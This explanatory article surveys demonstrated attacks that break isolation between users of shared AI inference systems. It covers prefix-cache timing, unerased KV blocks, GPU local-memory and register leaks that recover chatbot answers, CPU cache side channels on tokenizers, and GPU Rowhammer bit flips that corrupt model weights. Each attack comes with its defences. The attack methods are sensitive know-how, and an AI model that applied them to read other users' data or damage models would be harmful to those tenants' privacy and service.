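# Isolation failures between users of shared AI inference systems: demonstrated attacks from hardware to serving software

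## How a shared inference system works and where it keeps state

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to answer requests. Large language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. They run on expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that a single customer would rarely keep busy, so companies that host these models run many customers' requests on the same GPUs at once. Each customer or user sharing the system is called a tenant, and no tenant should learn anything about another's requests. Isolation fails when one tenant's data reaches another, or when one tenant's requests change what another receives.

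The core of a shared inference service is the serving engine, which queues requests, runs the model on the GPUs and returns tokens. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source engines. Large services add many other components around the engine. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026), a survey of serving systems, traces a request through a gateway, a router, a pool of GPUs that reads the prompt, a fast network and another pool of GPUs that writes the answer. Isolation failures start at these stages because each one keeps state after the request has left or serves several tenants at once.

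### From the client to the queue

The client sends its prompt over an encrypted connection to a gateway, which checks the tenant's key and quota and picks a deployment (one running copy of the model). Opening a new connection for every request is slow, so gateways and web servers keep a pool of open connections to databases and other back-end services and reuse each one for successive requests. If a request ends early and leaves its reply unread in the connection, the next request to use that connection may read it.

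Gateways also keep records of failures. When a deployment returns errors, the open-source gateway LiteLLM can stop sending it requests for a "cooldown" period, five seconds by default. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that tenants with separate keys and quotas still share these records. In one test, a tenant that had used up its own request limit sent two more requests, each naming a deployment that another tenant relied on. The gateway rejected both requests without contacting any model but still put both deployments on cooldown, so the other tenant's traffic went to a fallback. An attacker has to know the deployments' identifiers, which the researchers supplied for the test; they did not measure how hard the identifiers are to discover. Their fix marks such rejections at the point where the gateway generates them, so that they no longer affect the shared record.

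Behind the gateway, a load balancer chooses a machine, and the engine there puts the request in a queue. At each step, the engine selects some requests, runs the model once and releases the resulting tokens. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten mainstream schedulers and found that all of them work this way. By default they admit requests in order of arrival, and they usually cap the tokens per step (at 2,048 to 16,384 in vLLM, depending on memory). The queue is shared state even if nobody can read its contents, because one tenant's workload affects when the requests behind it finish.

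### Prefill and the KV cache

The model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. It processes the whole prompt in parallel during prefill and produces the first token of the answer, then generates the remaining tokens one at a time during decode. The delay between sending the request and receiving the first token, called the time to first token, is mostly queueing and prefill.

At every layer of the model, each token $i$ gets a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Attention, the operation through which a token draws on the text before it, compares the token's query with all the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

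$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ measures how well the key of token $j$ matches the query of token $i$, $o_i$ is the resulting average, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sums stop at $i$, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when later tokens arrive, and the engine can store them in a KV cache. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the model processes 1,499 tokens in total with a KV cache. Without one, it would reprocess all the text so far for each new token, for a total of 624,750 tokens.

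The KV cache takes up a lot of memory. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated that it needs 800 KB for each token in a model of 13 billion parameters. Each of the model's 40 layers stores two vectors of 5,120 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore fills 1.6 GB. On a 40 GB GPU, the model's weights took about 65% of the memory and left roughly 30% for the KV cache, enough for about seven texts of that length. Earlier engines wasted much of this space by reserving room for the longest answer a request might produce, and as little as 20% of it held actual tokens. PagedAttention, which Kwon and colleagues built into vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them on demand, much as an operating system does with pages of memory. It raised throughput two to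 four times at the same latency. *GraniKV* (2026), a later design for paging the cache, describes PagedAttention as the standard mechanism in serving systems.

Isolation depends more on what happens to a block after use than on how the engine allocates it. In vLLM, a block holds 16 tokens by default, a table records which blocks belong to which request, and a finished request's blocks return to a common pool (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). The next request to use those blocks may come from a different user. Engines usually do not erase blocks before reusing them, because erasing takes time and the new request will overwrite them anyway. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this practice at the hosting company Cloudflare. Until a block is overwritten, it contains residual data, meaning data left in memory by the finished request.

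Engines also put these leftovers to use. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache of a prompt so that a later request starting with the same text can reuse it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documents the method. The engine gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous block's hash, the block's own tokens and some optional extra values:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ \text{tokens}_n,\ \text{extras}_n)$$

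Each hash depends on the one before it, so a match on the third block means the first two also match, barring a hash collision. The engine looks up a new request's blocks in order and computes only what follows the last match. Finding the request's opening text in the cache is called a cache hit. Blocks stay in the cache after their request ends, until the engine needs the memory and reassigns the least recently used ones. According to Sun and Xiao, providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours.

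The savings are large, especially for software agents that resend the same long history with each turn. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached input at 10% of the normal input price for most of the company's models and at 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.2. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes how Cloudflare got its heaviest internal users to send a header that routes each session back to the region holding its cache. The share of input tokens found in the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%, which halved the share left to compute.

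None of this strictly requires tenants to share a cache, since much of the reuse comes from a customer's own earlier turns. Anthropic never shares caches between organizations, and other commercial providers similarly isolate them by organization, workspace or account. But resellers and applications often serve many end users through one account, and account-level isolation does not separate those users. Operators who run vLLM themselves get prefix caching by default but must attach a salt to requests to get isolation. The salt is a value mixed into the first block's hash so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. According to vLLM's documentation, this protects users "without compromising performance". That is true of the hashing, but tenants with different salts can no longer reuse cache entries for text they have in common, a loss that Sun and Xiao count.

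### Decode, batches and the split across machines

To produce one token in decode, the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory, which is about 26 GB for the 13-billion-parameter model above. If the GPU processes thirty requests in the same step, the same read yields thirty tokens. A group of requests processed together is called a batch, and batching is probably the strongest reason to put unrelated users on the same GPU.

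Older systems kept a batch together until its longest answer was complete. Continuous batching removes finished requests and adds waiting ones after every step. Orca, the system that introduced this scheduling for language models, achieved 36.9 times the throughput of an earlier engine at comparable latency on a 175-billion-parameter model, according to results cited by Sisodia.

Within a step, vLLM joins the tokens of all requests into one long sequence and uses position indices and masks to restrict each token's attention to its own request. At this point, the tenants' data is in one process on one GPU, and only correct bookkeeping keeps it separate. Tenants can affect each other even when the bookkeeping is correct. A larger batch takes longer, and because the order of arithmetic operations on a GPU can vary with batch size, the other requests in a batch may alter the last digits of a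 request's results.

The GPU carries out each inference step as a series of small programs called kernels. A kernel keeps its working data in registers and on-chip memory next to the arithmetic units and reads the rest through caches, some of which serve the whole chip. Values can remain in any of these places after the kernel ends, until something overwrites or clears them. Programs running on the chip at the same time compete for the same caches and memory channels.

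On a GPU, arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode. When both run on one machine, a long prompt delays other users' next tokens. Many services now run the phases on separate machines and copy the KV cache from one to the other. Chen and colleagues found that this cut the 90th-percentile time per output token from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30 on the same number of GPUs. *DistServe* (2024), which presented an early design of this kind, reported up to 7.4 times lower cost per query within fixed latency targets. The planning model in *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) gives a smaller saving of 35% to 46%, with a slower first token because copying the cache adds 1.8 times the prefill time. In that model, the split is not viable when the first token must arrive within 100 milliseconds. Sisodia adds that separating the phases does not raise throughput by itself, and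 that the gains come from the whole configuration, including batching, routing and cache reuse.

Splitting prefill and decode across machines creates more copies of a tenant's data to isolate. The tenant's prompt, in the form of keys and values, is held on a prefill machine, then sent over a network to the memory of a decode machine. Cloudflare also shares the cache among all machines in a cluster, with overflow stored on solid-state drives so that sessions stay cached for longer. Anthropic states that it holds this data in memory only.

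The answer then returns through the load balancer and the gateway, normally as a stream of tokens sent as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text in transit but not the size or timing of each packet.

### Leakage, contamination and break-ins

A side channel is a path by which secret data affects something an outsider can observe, such as timing, without anyone sending the outsider the data. In the standard example, which uses the prefix cache, an attacker submits a guess at another tenant's prompt. If the first token comes back unusually fast, that suggests the text was already in the cache. This leak occurs even though every component works as designed. It violates the ideal of noninterference, under which changing one tenant's secrets changes nothing that another tenant can observe.

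Contamination occurs when one tenant's data or influence enters the output that another tenant receives. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes how a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang and exposed KV cache blocks across requests; Cornelißen puts the number of affected answers at 155. Contamination often needs no attacker, and a single answer containing a stranger's text can be enough to reveal it. Evidence from timing leaks is statistical because a fast reply can have other causes, and the victim cannot detect the leak from the answer.

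In a break-in, the attacker runs code inside the service and removes the boundary between users instead of finding a way around it. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known vulnerability in an older version of vLLM to replace the function that looks up a request's KV blocks, so that it always returned the first user's blocks. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then both received a greeting addressed to Alice. To Bob, this looks exactly like contamination, but the causes and remedies differ. Their defence tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory and blocks any mixing. It does not cover side channels, so a system that enforced ownership perfectly could still answer faster after a cache hit.

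### Four attackers

An attacker who is an ordinary remote customer controls only the content and timing of requests sent from legitimate accounts. Sun and Xiao describe this attacker as staying within the rate limits, knowing nothing about other tenants' traffic, and seeing only the text, timing, error codes and billing records of its own requests. Anyone who can pay for access can be this attacker, so results obtained under these conditions are directly relevant to public services.

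An attacker who can run their own code on the same GPU or host as the victim can do far more than one who can only send prompts to a hosted model. Their code can measure contention for caches and memory, or request memory that another program has just released. Customers who rent a share of a GPU have this access, but customers who can only send prompts do not, so an attack that needs native code is weak evidence of what prompt-only customers could do.

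The network observer does not need an account on the service. An internet provider, or someone on the same wireless network, can record the encrypted packets between a user and the service and draw inferences from their sizes and timing.

An operator or supplier already has inside access. An administrator of the host can inspect its memory, have devices read GPU memory directly, or attack the hardware physically. A supplier can tamper with a model or an engine before the first request arrives. The usual protections between tenants do little against the operator, because the operator administers them.

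A defence against a strong attacker does not necessarily cover the weaker ones among these four. Shi and colleagues offer a version of their system that uses an enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read. Like the basic version, it leaves side channels out of its threat model, so a remote customer could still time cache hits on a machine whose administrator cannot read the prompts. A salt keeps other customers from probing the cache but gives no protection from the administrator or from someone watching the network. Results for an attack or a defence hold for the attacker in the experiment, and extending them to any other attacker needs a separate argument.

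| Layer | Shared state | Attacker needed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Network observer | Side channel |
| Gateway | Connection pools | None (accident) or remote customer | Contamination |
| Gateway | Failure and cooldown records | Remote customer | Contamination by influence; denial of service |
| Scheduler | Queue and work per step | Remote customer | Side channel |
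| Prefix cache | Reusable KV blocks | Remote customer | Side channel |
| KV block pool and transfer | Unerased blocks, block tables | None (accident) or remote customer | Contamination |
| Batch | One model run for many tenants | Remote customer or model supplier | Contamination; side channel |
| GPU hardware | Registers, on-chip memory, caches | Program on the same machine | Side channel; exposure of residual data |
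| Serving software | Process holding all tenants' data | Anyone who gets code to run in it | Break-in |
| Host machine | CPU and GPU memory | Operator | Direct reading |

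## Data left behind in GPU memory

A GPU has three main levels of memory, and a kernel can leave data behind in all of them. Registers are the smallest and fastest. They hold the numbers that each thread, one of the many parallel strands of work in a kernel, is currently computing with. A large GPU has dozens of compute units, which are blocks of arithmetic circuits, and each contains a small local memory, usually 16 to 64 KB. NVIDIA calls this shared memory. Global memory is the main store of many gigabytes, which every compute unit can reach, but more slowly than local memory. It holds the model's weights and the KV cache, and kernels copy data they will use repeatedly from there into local memory.

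### Why the next program can read it

The operating system may not wipe the main processor's memory as soon as a program releases it, but it guarantees that the next program finds zeros there. GPUs manage their own memory outside the operating system's control, and *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) pointed out that they did not guarantee this.

The need to clear local memory between kernels is easy to overlook. The GPU reserves some local memory for each kernel at launch, and the programming standards don't guarantee that its contents last until the next kernel. A correctly written kernel therefore writes to local memory before reading from it. Old contents cannot change its results, so clearing them looks like wasted time. GPU makers also developed their chips for graphics, where speed mattered most and earlier security flaws had few serious consequences.

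Researchers have known about such leaks for more than a decade. In *CUDA Leaks* (2013), Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani exploited register spilling on NVIDIA GPUs, in which data overflows to global memory when a kernel needs more registers than are available. A program that requested 8,192 registers could get access to global memory locations that still belonged to another program. The attack leaked 64 KB in two runs.

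### Listening to a chatbot through local memory

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed that local memory also leaks on many newer GPUs, and that an attacker can use the leak to follow someone else's conversation with a chatbot. They tested each GPU with two programs. A "writer" filled local memory with a known value, and a "listener" reserved local memory and copied out its contents without writing to it first. GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting another, so the two programs took turns. If the listener found the writer's value, the GPU was vulnerable. The listener needed no special privileges, and it worked across user accounts and across containers, the packaged environments that servers use to keep programs apart.

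The demonstration used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card with 84 compute units of 64 KB each. One run of the listener can therefore copy out

$$84 \times 65{,}536 \text{ bytes} = 5{,}505{,}024 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.5 \text{ MB}$$

The victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. Sorensen and Khlaaf put the total leak at 181 MB per query, which is 33 times the GPU's 5.5 MB of local memory. The model has about 33 layers, so the total corresponds to one full copy of that memory per layer in a single pass through the model. Each pass produces one token, so a long answer would expose far more.

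Even so, the attacker cannot recover most of the computation directly. Each copy is about half weights and half layer inputs, and many layers have hundreds of megabytes of both. The attack therefore has two steps. The attacker first collects weights from all the layers, about 80 MB in total, and compares them with publicly available models. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this comparison would be straightforward and did not measure how often it succeeds. Once the attacker has identified the model, they can download its weights and need only the data derived from the victim's text.

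The output layer supplies that data in a very small package. By the last step, the model has condensed everything it computed from the text so far into one vector $h$. The output layer compares $h$ with a weight vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary and gives each token a score:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot h$$

These scores determine the next token. This layer's weights take up about 128 MB, but $h$ is only about 4 KB. Because every score is computed from $h$, efficient code keeps the whole vector in local memory, where the attacker's listener can copy it. The attacker multiplies it by the public weights, obtains the token and waits for the next one. The attacker doesn't need to know the prompt or repeat the earlier layers, because $h$ already contains their result. The vector was also easy to find among the leftover data, because a 4 KB run of numbers with zeros on either side almost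 always came from the output layer.

The recovered answers contained several kinds of error. A token appeared twice when the listener ran twice before the model had computed the next one, and a token was missing when the listener ran too late. Sometimes the listener misidentified other data as the output layer and printed meaningless text. It also sometimes read a slightly damaged vector, which produced a word of similar meaning. In the published example, "Facebook" appeared in a text that mentioned companies such as Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf judged the recovered text more than sufficient to uncover the response but gave no error rate.

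The researchers also changed the victim's software. Its version of llama.cpp stored partial results in local memory instead of the whole vector, so they replaced that part with their own, more conventional code. They say a more complex calculation would work against the original, but they did not demonstrate it. The experiment is strong evidence that the hardware leaks and that a leaked vector reveals the answer, but weaker evidence of how much an attacker would recover from an unmodified program.

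### Which chips leaked, and what their makers changed

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested devices from seven vendors and found the leak on those from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm.

| Vendor | Local memory in the tests | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked on all three GPUs | Optional protective mode, released from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leaked on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air (A12 chip) and a MacBook Air (M2) | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; the iPad no longer leaked in January 2024, the MacBook still did |
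| Qualcomm | Leaked on both phones | Firmware 2.07 fixed some devices |
| Imagination | Only zeros, but Google found the leak on other models | Fix in the December 2023 driver kit |
| Arm | Values other than zero, which Arm said were not a leak | Said its devices were unaffected |
| NVIDIA | Only zeros | Said its devices were unaffected |
| Intel | Only zeros | No reply |

The NVIDIA result matters most for large AI services because NVIDIA dominates that market. It is based on tests of a single consumer card, the GeForce RTX 4070, and the company's own statement. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, also recorded that the testing had not found the problem on NVIDIA devices. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that NVIDIA had already fixed such leaks because of the earlier research on its chips.

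NVIDIA's software has had related faults since. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-53869* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in an NVIDIA memory driver for Linux that could leak uninitialised memory. Such fixes can spread unevenly. *CVE-2024-53869* from Debian, a Linux distribution, lists the driver packages in the "bookworm" and "trixie" releases as fixed and the one in the older "bullseye" release as vulnerable.

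AMD's fix is the best documented and requires the most from customers. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops different processes (running programs) from using the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default, so a fully updated machine may still leak data until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects the mode to reduce performance by an amount that depends on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel, plus a smaller loss from clearing the registers. In June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure, AMD released the Windows driver for the card used in the demonstration. For several older data-centre cards, including the Radeon PRO V520 and V620, AMD tells customers to contact its engineers.

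### Leftovers in registers

GPU registers can leak data even after local memory has been cleared. *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) found that GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm let a new kernel read register values left by an earlier one. On the Apple and Qualcomm chips, everything in the registers stayed readable, including intermediate results. On the NVIDIA chips, only values that the earlier kernel had written to memory could leak, and only half of those from each group of 32 threads.

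That was still enough to recover text. The researchers attacked GPT-2, an early open language model from OpenAI, on an NVIDIA RTX 2070. GPT-2 begins by converting each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adding a second vector for the token's position. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, there are only

$$50{,}257 \times 1{,}024 = 51{,}463{,}168$$

possible results. An attacker who has the public model can compute them in advance and search the leaked data for matches. Pustelnik and colleagues accepted a match when 16 consecutive numbers agreed. They reported no false or missing tokens, at 22.5 seconds of computation per token. The method recovers text on its way into the model, so it can expose the prompt as well as the answer. They expect it to carry over to larger models, which also begin by turning tokens into vectors, but they tested only GPT-2.

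To estimate how much data could leak, the researchers had two cooperating programs pass messages through data left in GPU registers. The highest rates were 413 megabits per second on Apple GPUs, 241 on NVIDIA and 19 on Qualcomm. An attacker would get less from a victim that does not cooperate, because the attacker would have to separate the useful values from those left by every other program on the GPU.

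This attack takes more skill than LeftoverLocals. Ordinary compilers never produced code that read an unset register, so the researchers had to write or alter the GPU's machine code by hand. All three vendors reproduced the flaw and, in January 2024, were working on fixes. AMD was not part of the study but later offered its optional mode as a defense against this leak too. In February 2026, AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* still gave only late-2025 target dates for some older cards' Windows drivers.

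### Who could use these leaks

Both attacks require the attacker to run their own code on the victim's GPU. A customer of a hosted chatbot cannot do this, and so cannot use either attack to see anyone else's data.

The risk is greater where people share a GPU and run their own programs on it. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak on multi-user Linux servers and on desktop computers. They thought large cloud providers were unlikely to be exposed, because these usually give each customer a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one, but they had no conclusive evidence. GPU partitioning has its own weaknesses, and some services do share GPUs between customers. Pustelnik and colleagues cite a Google container service that lets up to 48 tenants share one. On phones, Sorensen and Khlaaf could not keep a listener running in the background while the victim's app was in front, so the attacker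 had to show both apps side by side or switch quickly between them. Websites were not a practical route for the attack because the browser interfaces that the two teams examined set this memory to zero before use.

Victims are unlikely to notice the attack, because GPUs do not check for or log reads of uninitialised memory, and the attacker's listening program barely slows the machine.

### Clearing memory on release

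A kernel can protect its own data by overwriting local memory with zeros just before it ends. However, the compiler may remove this step, because compilers speed up programs by deleting work that doesn't affect the result, and the kernel never reads the zeros. Programmers can mark the memory as "volatile", which tells the compiler to keep every access. It is hard to check that the compiler did so, because applications rarely store the finished GPU code and few tools can analyse it. Most AI programs also take their kernels from highly optimised libraries that their users never edit.

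The driver can clear memory itself, which spares application developers this work. However, Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, cleared local memory on AMD GPUs by launching a second kernel after each computation, so another program's listener could run between the two and read all the data left there. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the computation and the clearing must form one step that no other kernel can interrupt. For registers, Pustelnik and colleagues consider it simplest to have the GPU's firmware clear them whenever a new kernel receives them. Only the vendor can make that change, because GPUs typically reject firmware that the vendor has not signed. Zeroing registers at the end of a kernel would work on the Apple and Qualcomm chips but not on NVIDIA's.

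Overwriting memory can have very little effect on speed. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, changed llama.cpp so that it set the KV cache to zero after use. Across 50 requests to each of four models, average response time changed by less than 0.6%, and for one model it was slightly shorter with clearing. The larger slowdown in AMD's mode comes from giving up parallel use of the GPU.

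Finding every copy is harder. Ibrahim and colleagues had twelve tenants use one server in turn, then searched its main memory for their prompts. They found 110 copies of text from 11 of the 12 tenants. When the server was set to clear the KV cache and some text buffers, 78 copies remained, still from 11 tenants. Decoding the request, inserting the text into the model's chat format and enlarging the buffers had each duplicated the prompt, and the server had released the old memory without wiping it. Running part of the model on a GPU did not remove these copies from main memory. Reading them requires access to the server's memory, for instance through another program under the same user account, so remote customers cannot carry out this attack either.

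Protection between processes also does not protect tenants whose requests share one serving engine process. AMD's mode clears registers when the GPU switches processes, but stale KV cache blocks inside the engine can still leak to an ordinary customer who runs no code of their own on the GPU.

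## Contention and bit flips on shared chips

Clearing memory protects data that a program leaves behind, but not data it is still using. Programs running at the same time on one machine compete for caches and memory, so an attacker can learn about other programs by timing the memory accesses of their own. An attacker can also corrupt other programs' data, because repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in adjacent rows. Both attacks, like LeftoverLocals, require the attacker to run their own code on the victim's machine.

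### How a cache reveals what a neighbour read

Processors keep recently used data in caches because main memory is slow. A cache stores data in lines, usually 64 bytes each. If the line a program needs is in the cache, access is fast. Otherwise, the program waits while the processor fetches the line from memory. Each processor core has its own small caches, and all cores share a larger one. With simultaneous multithreading, many processors also run two programs on one core at once, and those programs share even the smallest and fastest cache, L1.

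The attacker cannot read the victim's cache lines, but can time how long its own memory accesses take. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two standard ways of doing this. One, Flush+Reload, works when the attacker and the victim share a page of memory, as programs normally do when they load the same software library. The attacker removes a line of that page from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim used the line in the meantime.

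Prime+Probe works without shared memory. A cache is divided into sets, and a line's address determines which set can hold it. The attacker fills the sets with their own data, lets the victim run and then times access to that data again. A slow access means the victim's activity pushed some of the attacker's data out of that set. Prime+Probe is less precise than Flush+Reload because many addresses map to each set.

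Both methods reveal which memory locations the victim accessed, but not their contents. An attacker can still learn a secret when the location depends on it. Language models repeatedly use a token's number as a position in a table, so the position reveals the token.

### Recovering text from a shared processor

A model starts by looking up each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, in a table with one row per token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) showed that an attacker can detect these lookups through the processor's cache. Because the model feeds each new token back into itself, the lookups expose the answer as well as the prompt. The prompt's tokens appear in scrambled order, since the model processes them in parallel, but the answer's tokens appear one at a time. The attacker can tell from this change of pace where the answer begins. Noise in the cache adds some false tokens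 and hides some real ones.

Adiletta and Sunar attacked the same table in *Spill the Beans* (2025). According to Weiss and colleagues, the attack used Flush+Reload to recover tokens and parts of API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to online services.

Researchers disagree about how many real systems leak this way. *I Know What You Said* argues that the lookup typically runs on the main processor because this is cheaper, even when a GPU does the rest. Weiss and colleagues reply that if the whole model fits in GPU memory, as it often does, the table stays there too and the processor's cache reveals nothing about it. Both attacks also need access to the model's data through shared memory. In *Spill the Beans*, this required a non-default setting that gives the processor and the GPU a common memory.

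Weiss and colleagues therefore targeted the detokeniser, the program that looks up the text for each token number the model outputs. It normally runs on the main processor, wherever the model runs. They used Flush+Reload on the detokeniser's shared code to tell when a lookup was about to happen, and Prime+Probe on the L1 cache to observe the lookup itself. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, Flush+Reload detected 97.66% of them with no false alarms.

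The second part gives a much weaker signal. On a typical processor with 64 cache sets and memory pages of 4,096 bytes, if each table entry takes $E$ bytes, token number $r$ falls into set

$$c(r) = \left\lfloor \frac{rE \bmod 4096}{64} \right\rfloor$$

The tests used two models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3, with vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. On average, each set is therefore shared by about 500 tokens for Phi-3-mini and 2,000 for Llama 3. A classifier that predicted the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time. The researchers instead sorted the measurements into 64 groups and trained another language model to turn a sequence of groups into text. This works because few sequences of ordinary words fit a long sequence of groups.

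The attacker must first learn how the victim's table is laid out, by sending prompts to the same server and measuring the cache while it answers. This took about six minutes with 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat lists of tokens. Using about 7,650 ordinary prompts, which would look less suspicious, took three hours and gave nearly the same accuracy. The layout changes when the server restarts, so the attacker then has to learn it again.

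| Test | Processor | Reconstructions judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, first 32 tokens | Intel i7-8650U and i7-11700K | 26% to 62% |
| General chat, whole answers | Intel i7-8650U and i7-11700K | 57% to 87% |
| General chat, first 32 tokens | Intel i9-13950HX (newer) | 32% to 38% |
| Live attack on the agent OpenClaw, first 32 tokens | Not given separately | 30% |

These figures are probably too high. The language model that graded the results, GPT-4.1-mini, accepted a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as a match for one about "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" because the rest of the sentence was nearly right. In every test except OpenClaw, the researchers also recorded the cache measurements separately and matched them to existing texts afterwards. The OpenClaw test is the best guide to a real attack, and its success rate was about half that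 of the comparable controlled test.

Attackers can also target mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses a few sub-networks, or experts, for each token, so the choice reveals information about the text. *MoEcho* (2025) identified four side channels that reveal which experts run and when. The researchers used them to recover prompts and responses from text models and models that also handle images, on CPUs and GPUs. They ran every test on local laboratory servers. According to Weiss and colleagues, the GPU version reads hardware performance counters and the CPU version needs shared memory pages that hold the experts, so a machine that denies tenants both is not vulnerable to the attack in that form.

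Turning off simultaneous multithreading blocks the L1 part of the detokeniser attack but reduces performance by 25% to 35%. Reshuffling the table or restarting the server only forces the attacker to learn the layout again. Operating systems can also divide caches between programs, and a stricter approach called time protection clears whatever the system cannot divide. Consumer systems generally do neither. A hosted service can more simply avoid running customers' code on the machines that serve its models.

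### Contention on GPUs and the limits of partitioning

Programs also compete for caches inside GPUs and for the fast links that join several GPUs in one server. Dutta and colleagues extended cache attacks to multi-GPU systems in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023). *NVBleed* (2025) measured contention on the links. These measurements expose how programs communicate between GPUs, but not which memory addresses they use. Two tenants with separate GPUs in the same server may still share these links.

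*NVBleed* demonstrates two covert channels, in which a program on one GPU deliberately signals to a partner on another, and two side-channel attacks, in which the victim does not cooperate. The researchers tested on their own DGX-1 server with P100 GPUs and on a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. Both side-channel attacks ran inside a single virtual machine, so they did not cross the boundary between two cloud customers.

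Tenants commonly share a GPU in one of two ways. With time-slicing, they take turns using the whole chip, but their data can stay in the same memory throughout. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the chip into hardware partitions that run at the same time. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar explain in *GPUHammer* (2025) that MIG divides the memory by channel, where each channel is a separate path between the GPU and its memory chips. Tenants in different partitions therefore do not keep data in the same bank, which is a block of rows within a memory chip.

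MIG partitions still share some hardware. The GPU translates the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones, and keeps recent translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang and colleagues worked out the structure of these buffers and found that all partitions share the last-level buffer. Two cooperating programs could use it to pass data between partitions. This shows that isolation is incomplete, but it is weaker evidence about what an attacker could learn from an unsuspecting neighbour.

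Memory chips are another source of contention. *Not so Refreshing*, a 2025 study, found that a familiar timing attack on ordinary computer memory did not work on GPU memory, because GPUs manage the memory's internal buffers differently. The researchers instead exploited Refresh Management, a feature that counts how often programs open rows in a memory bank and blocks the bank at a limit so that the chip can refresh its cells. Memory makers introduced this feature to stop Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data, but it also created a new way to leak data, because the delay depends on how heavily programs use the bank.

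### Flipping bits in a neighbour's model

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip regularly refreshes every row of cells. Opening a row to read it also disturbs the charge in nearby rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips. The program reads only its own memory, so access permissions don't stop it.

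Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues were the first to show it on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. This memory refreshes all its rows every 23 milliseconds, in about 16,384 short intervals. The researchers managed 24 row openings per interval, or

$$24 \times 16{,}384 = 393{,}216$$

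in each full refresh period. They could not spend all of them on one row, because the chip looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. It can track only 16 rows per bank, so the researchers added decoy rows to overwhelm it. With 24 rows in rotation, each opened 16,384 times per refresh period, and the weakest cell flipped after about 12,300. That small margin helps explain why they found only eight flips in four banks, after 30 hours on each. They found none on a cloud A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

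A single flip can still ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

where $s$ gives the sign, $e$ is a five-bit exponent and $m$ holds the remaining digits. Changing the top bit of $e$ from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and swamps the others.

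Lin and colleagues tested this on five image-recognition models, assuming an attacker and a victim who take turns on the same GPU. The attacker finds a weak cell in their own memory and releases that memory, which the victim's model then occupies. The memory manager in the test made this easier by reusing released memory immediately. With the most damaging flip, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08%.

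The researchers reported the worst result from 50 attempts per model, although eight attempts were enough to reduce accuracy by over 99% on average. Two of the four flips they tried hit less important bits and left average accuracy almost unchanged, and none hit the most damaging position in models with 32-bit weights. They did not test language models.

### From damaged models to control of the machine

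Research in 2026 showed that Rowhammer attacks on GPUs can threaten the whole machine. The attacks target page tables, which determine what physical memory each program can reach. GPUs keep these tables in their own memory. If an attacker flips the right bit, an entry in their own page table can point to another page table, which they can then edit to reach anything in GPU memory. On a shared inference server, that could include the model's weights and every tenant's KV cache.

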